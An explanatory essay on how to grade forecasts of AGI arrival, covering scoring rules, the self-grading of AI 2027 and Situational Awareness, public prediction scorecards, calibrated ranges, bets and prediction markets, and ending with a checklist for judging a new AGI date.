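A count of hits and misses treats a forecaster who said 51% the same as one who said 99%. Scoring rules use the probabilities. The Brier score, as before, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The logarithmic penalty uses q, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. If someone said 20% and the event didn't happen, q is 0.8. Then

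Logarithmic penalty = average of −ln(q)

Lower is better on both scores, and forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance expects a Brier score of 0.16 if she says 20% and 0.20 if she says 1%.

Suppose several people are asked every January whether a particular breakthrough will happen that year. None of them ever changes their answer, and the breakthrough happens in the fourth year.

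| Answer each year | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.61 | 1.75 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 1.16 |

The person who said 20% has a squared error of 0.04 in each of the three years without a breakthrough and 0.64 in the fourth, for an average of 0.19. The person who kept announcing that the breakthrough would come next year does worst on both measures, even though it eventually came.

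The person who said 1% does very slightly better than a coin flip on the Brier score, at 0.245, but much worse on the logarithmic penalty, because the Brier score for a single forecast can't exceed 1 while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Her Brier score is 0.25 lower than the coin flip's in each of the three years without the event, or 0.75 in all, and 0.73 higher in the fourth. Her logarithmic penalty is about 0.68 lower in each of the first three years, or 2.05 in all, and 3.91 higher in the fourth. If she had said 0%, it would have been infinite. The logarithmic rule is the better choice for people who would suffer badly from relying on a "virtually impossible" that turned out wrong.

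Neither score is much evidence of who forecasts better, because each person repeated one opinion and a single date decided all four results. If the breakthrough had come in the first year, the 90% forecaster would have had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01. If it had come in the third year, the 1% forecaster would have scored 0.33, clearly worse than the coin.

We also can't infer the right probability from the sequence. Three quiet years followed by a breakthrough would happen 7% of the time if the yearly chance were 10%, 10% of the time if it were 20%, and 9% of the time if it were 40%. To judge a forecaster, we need dozens of questions whose answers don't all depend on the same thing. Someone who has said every year since 2023 that AGI will arrive "next year", or that it won't, has given us roughly one data point.

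A score also needs a baseline. A coin flip is a poor baseline when the event is rare. A rule that gave the breakthrough a 5% chance every year would have scored 0.23, which the 20% forecaster beat only slightly. Simple formulas were hard to beat in the 2022 tournament.

### Grading *AI 2027* before 2027

If a forecaster predicts the steps leading to AGI as well as its date, other people can check those steps. The best-known attempt to do this is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that automates coding and then research. During 2027, the AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence, a period *AI 2027* calls takeoff. The scenario also includes figures for benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations and computing power.

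In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario AI 2027. For each figure, it estimated the speed of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had a company worth $500 billion by June 2025, two or three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so progress on this measure was between a third and half of the predicted speed. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

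The authors averaged the results within each category and then combined the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They decided against this because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace and which they considered less informative than what AI could do. Their choice is reasonable and less flattering, but it changes the result by ten to twenty points.

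They then used the 65% to adjust the story's dates. In the story, takeoff starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so takeoff would start around December 2027 and, by the same arithmetic, end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Some grades depend on whether the forecast is checked against the model itself or the graph readers saw. METR's time horizons at 80% success were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which full coding automation arrives in March 2027. But the originally published graph contained an error, and the time horizons were growing at only 0.66 times the pace it showed. The first figure is the right one for judging the model, and the second for checking what readers were told.

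The hardest argument is about uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project graded uplift as behind schedule, mainly because it had since decided that uplift was lower at the start of 2025 than it had thought. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 over ten months, but later evidence shows that it rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The increase matched the prediction, but uplift ended where the scenario began, so a strict grader would say there had been no progress along the scenario's timeline. Both descriptions are accurate, but a single figure for pace can't convey both. One reader objected that hardly anyone had measured uplift properly and that most of the data came from people's impressions of their own productivity. The AI Futures Project replied that it also wished for better estimates.

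The descriptive predictions were easier to meet. The authors judged most of them on pace, but admitted that a passage about how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead, but estimated the actual lead at zero to two months.

Outsiders have also graded the scenario, at least one of them more favorably than its authors did. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and estimated that reality was about a month behind. A one-month delay after six months is roughly 83% of the predicted pace. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, which has no connection to the authors, gives each prediction a page with evidence on both sides and a note on what would change the verdict. Its maintainer uses AI agents to collect the evidence and approves every change himself. He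 also uses the authors' grades as a reference point, so his verdicts aren't fully independent of theirs.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had raised their estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The rise is partly a change in what they were measuring, because they dropped some older predictions from the calculation. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where they had done badly, and the late-2025 computing figures, where they had mostly done well. They also listed predictions that had missed. The story said China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which hadn't happened, and the survey they had chosen to measure public attention to AI had hardly moved.

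Even if every prediction for 2025 had been correct, the story's most important claim would have remained untested. The first two years of the story mostly continue existing trends. Its distinctive claim is that AI then speeds up its own development so much that superintelligence follows within a year, and until recently there was little evidence for or against this.

### Revising a forecast and moving a deadline

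Many readers thought the AI Futures Project had predicted AGI in 2027 and then postponed it. When the project published its AI 2027 scenario, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) blames the misunderstanding on several newspapers, which exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with newer medians or with results from a newer model.

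The most likely year and the median year can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. The launch announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, explained this and suggested reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". But the authors admit they hadn't reported their medians very prominently, and they had put 2027 in the title.

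A sceptic's forecast had the same problem. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) made some checkable claims, such as that nobody will use AI to make a video game of 2025 quality in one month by July 2027. In the comments, one of the scenario's authors replied that the whole team also had timelines longer than 2027, and asked when the sceptic thought the chance would reach 50%. The question was fair because "not in 2027" is compatible with both 2028 and 2100.

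The project has published its authors' past median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, defining AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows some of the forecasts by Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
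| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The earliest figures are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for instance, is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave for 2040. But the record includes reasons for changes in the estimates. Lifland moved his estimate from 2060 to 2050 in 2022 after he "badly underestimated" scores on the MATH and MMLU tests. In July 2025 he added two years to his estimate, partly because he had corrected errors in the group's model and partly because METR had found that AI tools slowed some programmers down.

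Both men then moved their forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast is for when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August his median was November 2027.

One of the methods behind the August forecast is simple enough for anyone to repeat. If U is the current speed-up that AI gives programmers, D is the number of months in which U − 1 doubles, and the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, then

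months to wait = D × log₂(19 / (U − 1))

With Kokotajlo's figures of U = 2 and D = 5, the wait is 21 months, which gives May 2028. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up, which would give September 2027. METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought this was too low. Using 1.2 would give May 2029, twenty months later than the staff's estimate would.

Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo treated the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been "subconsciously biased" towards inputs that confirmed their views.

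According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's later report on Anthropic implies that AI is speeding up progress by an amount the scenario had forecast for five months later. In February, this speedup had been one of the measures on which reality was furthest behind the scenario. All the authors now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

This looks like an update on evidence rather than just a new deadline, because the forecasters changed their forecast before the old date had passed. In February they had listed what they would watch during 2026, including studies of uplift, company revenue and time horizons, so they didn't choose the evidence after seeing it. They also kept the old forecasts online. Even their most aggressive model had made an acceleration this large look very unlikely, so a big revision was appropriate if METR is right.

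The direction of the revisions also matters. If a forecaster knows in January that she will be predicting 2030 by December, she should predict 2030 already. Honest revisions should therefore be hard to predict. Kokotajlo's date moved earlier, then later, then earlier again. Elon Musk's date for AI that surpasses people has moved in only one direction, and he narrowed the claim as he moved it. Some movement in one direction is legitimate, since anyone who thought AGI had a real chance of arriving in 2025 should have moved their date a little later when the year ended without it.

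The November forecast also has weaknesses. Its earliest date, February 2027, comes from a model that had just predicted METR's figure poorly, using only the runs that matched that figure. The group says it couldn't confidently explain why the model had been wrong. Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, which is somewhat reassuring, but several of them depend on the same information about Anthropic. The group has also changed the milestone it emphasises, from a superhuman coder to an automated coder to a superhuman researcher, so readers can't follow one number across its forecasts.

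The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though its authors are calling for a slowdown. If governments impose a pause in 2027, judges should treat the forecast as void instead of scoring it as right or wrong.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives a smaller example of the same practice. He had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant eight-hour time horizons by August. In August, horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, so he concluded that progress had been somewhat but not dramatically faster than usual. His reading of the data was sound, but it gave little warning that models would pass eight hours the following spring.

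### Two gradings of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher, and predicted trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race between the United States and China. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he later made the essay the basis of a $1.5 billion hedge fund. The fund could profit whether or not AGI arrives by 2027, so its returns are a poor test of his timeline.

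Jamie Harris tried a more direct check in *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026). *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026) graded eight predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

| Prediction | Harris, March 2026 | *Two-Year Scorecard*, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huge growth in AI investment | Ahead of the prediction | On track, exceeded |
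| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Benchmarks broadly met, but no "drop-in coworker" yet | On track |
| Open-source AI fades | Missed that it would thrive | Wrong |
| A US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Government response behind, deadline still to come | Open |
| AGI by 2027 | Unresolved, more credible than six months earlier | Open |

They differ mainly over the college graduates. The grader rates that prediction "on track" largely because of benchmark scores, such as 83% on a test of office tasks, but promises to change the verdict to "wrong" if, by the end of 2026, models still can't finish most entry-level office tasks without a person fixing their work. That is a much harder standard than the benchmarks, so the current grade makes the prediction look safer than it is.

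Readers argued most about the scorecard's grade for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download. The grader marked Aschenbrenner wrong for predicting that these models would "fade", because the best of them were only three to six months behind the leading models. One reader replied that investors were still putting money into the companies with the best private models, so those companies must have a lasting advantage. The grader answered that "fade" was clearly wrong but conceded that the margin wasn't huge. In effect, the grader was judging whether open models would get worse relative to private ones, while the reader was judging whether private models would stay valuable.

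Grading a prediction before its deadline can make the grade too harsh, as happened when Harris assessed Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast. Aschenbrenner had predicted a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure Harris could find in March was $60 billion. If that revenue doubled every six months, it would reach about $90 billion by the end of June. A reader complained that the grade was harsh with months still to go, and Harris agreed and softened the wording.

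The two gradings agree on most points, but this is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Claude did the analysis for Harris and much of the research for the scorecard, whose creator had also read Harris's evaluation before starting. Because the gradings rely on the same assistant and some of the same evidence, they are likely to share mistakes. The scorecard's best feature is that it states in advance what would change each verdict. But its test for AGI is whether AI has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by January 1, 2028, and the grader hasn't yet defined "meaningful".

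### Public scorecards

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review published by the investment firm Air Street Capital, has the longest-running scorecard. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. By its own count, 33 of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

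Nobody can say whether 48% is a good score, because the predictions came without probabilities. It would show almost perfect calibration if the forecasters had privately given each prediction a 50% chance, but very poor calibration if they had been 80% sure. They say that many of the events were unlikely, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, and that someone who predicted nothing unusual would have scored well. That is probably true, but measuring their skill would require asking other well-informed people for the odds before each year began.

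The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, and its authors have a commercial interest in looking perceptive. They have the most freedom when grading partial hits. Counting all thirteen partial hits as misses keeps the success rate at 48%, while counting them all as hits raises it to 67%. In the latest round, half of the ten grades were partial. One went to a forecast about opposition to data centres. That opposition did become a campaign issue, but the report had also predicted that it would affect the 2026 election results. However, the report keeps the original wording of its predictions and publishes a reason for each grade, so anyone can regrade them.

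They say their misses were mostly about timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer. They rightly count this as a miss, since the point of the forecast was the date.

### Asking for ranges

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) complained that many people had very confident opinions about AI's future and would have been equally confident five years earlier. He asked readers for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. When the answer was a number, he asked them to express their uncertainty by giving a range that they were 90% sure would contain it.

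Carlini (2025) analysed the forecasts before they could be graded. Even at that stage, if two people give 90% ranges that don't overlap, at least one of them will be wrong. After the deadline, a well-calibrated person who gave 90% ranges for 30 questions should find about three of the correct answers outside those ranges. Someone who finds twelve outside was far too confident, even if each forecast sounded sensible at the time.

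A good forecaster's ranges are narrow as well as calibrated, because people can cheat at calibration. A reader could answer 27 questions with "between zero and a trillion", give absurd ranges for the other three, and come out perfectly calibrated. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's range is much more likely to miss, but it would be far more useful if it proved right.

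### Bets and prediction markets

A bet forces two people to agree on a resolution criterion and makes exaggeration costly, but it reveals only limited information about their beliefs. In his bet with Miles Brundage, for example, Gary Marcus needed only about a 9% chance of winning to break even, so he could have accepted those odds whether he thought his chance was 20% or 99%. People also bet for publicity or to support a charity, and a stake that matters to a student may mean nothing to a billionaire.

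Prediction markets combine many people's bets into a price. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 30 cents suggests roughly a 30% chance. The questions are useful even to people who don't trade. *AI and Its Consequences* adapted several from the forecasting site Manifold and attached probabilities, such as an 85% chance that an AI would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Because that question specifies a test, a threshold and a deadline, there is little room for dispute about the result. Another question, whether AI will "meaningfully outperform" most trained people at forecasting world events, needs more definition.

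Prediction market prices are harder to interpret when the event is far away. Suppose traders agree that there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, and they can earn 5% a year elsewhere. They shouldn't pay more than 31 cents today for a contract that pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived. A reader who treats that price as a probability will conclude that traders see a 31% chance.

Traders who expect AGI to make everybody rich have little reason to want the winnings from a bet on it, and those who expect it to kill everybody don't expect to be alive to collect. Both may therefore pay less for early dates than they believe those dates are worth. Two people can avoid this problem if the sceptic pays first. For example, he could give a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist would repay $200 in 2032 if humanity still exists. The sceptic then has to trust that the pessimist will still have the money.

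### A checklist for a new AGI date

1. Find the transcript, recording or archived page, and read the sentences around the date.
2. Work out what the speaker means by AGI and what would have to happen, by when, for the forecast to be wrong.
3. See whether the year is a median, the single most likely year or only a possibility, and whether the forecast comes with conditions.
4. Look for the speaker's other dated predictions, including the ones nobody quotes, and have someone without a stake grade them.
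5. Compare the results with a simple rule, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues".
6. If the speaker has changed the date before, check when, in which direction and for what stated reason.
7. Find out what the speaker expects to see within the next year, and make a note to look.
8. Put anyone who says AGI is decades away through the same steps.
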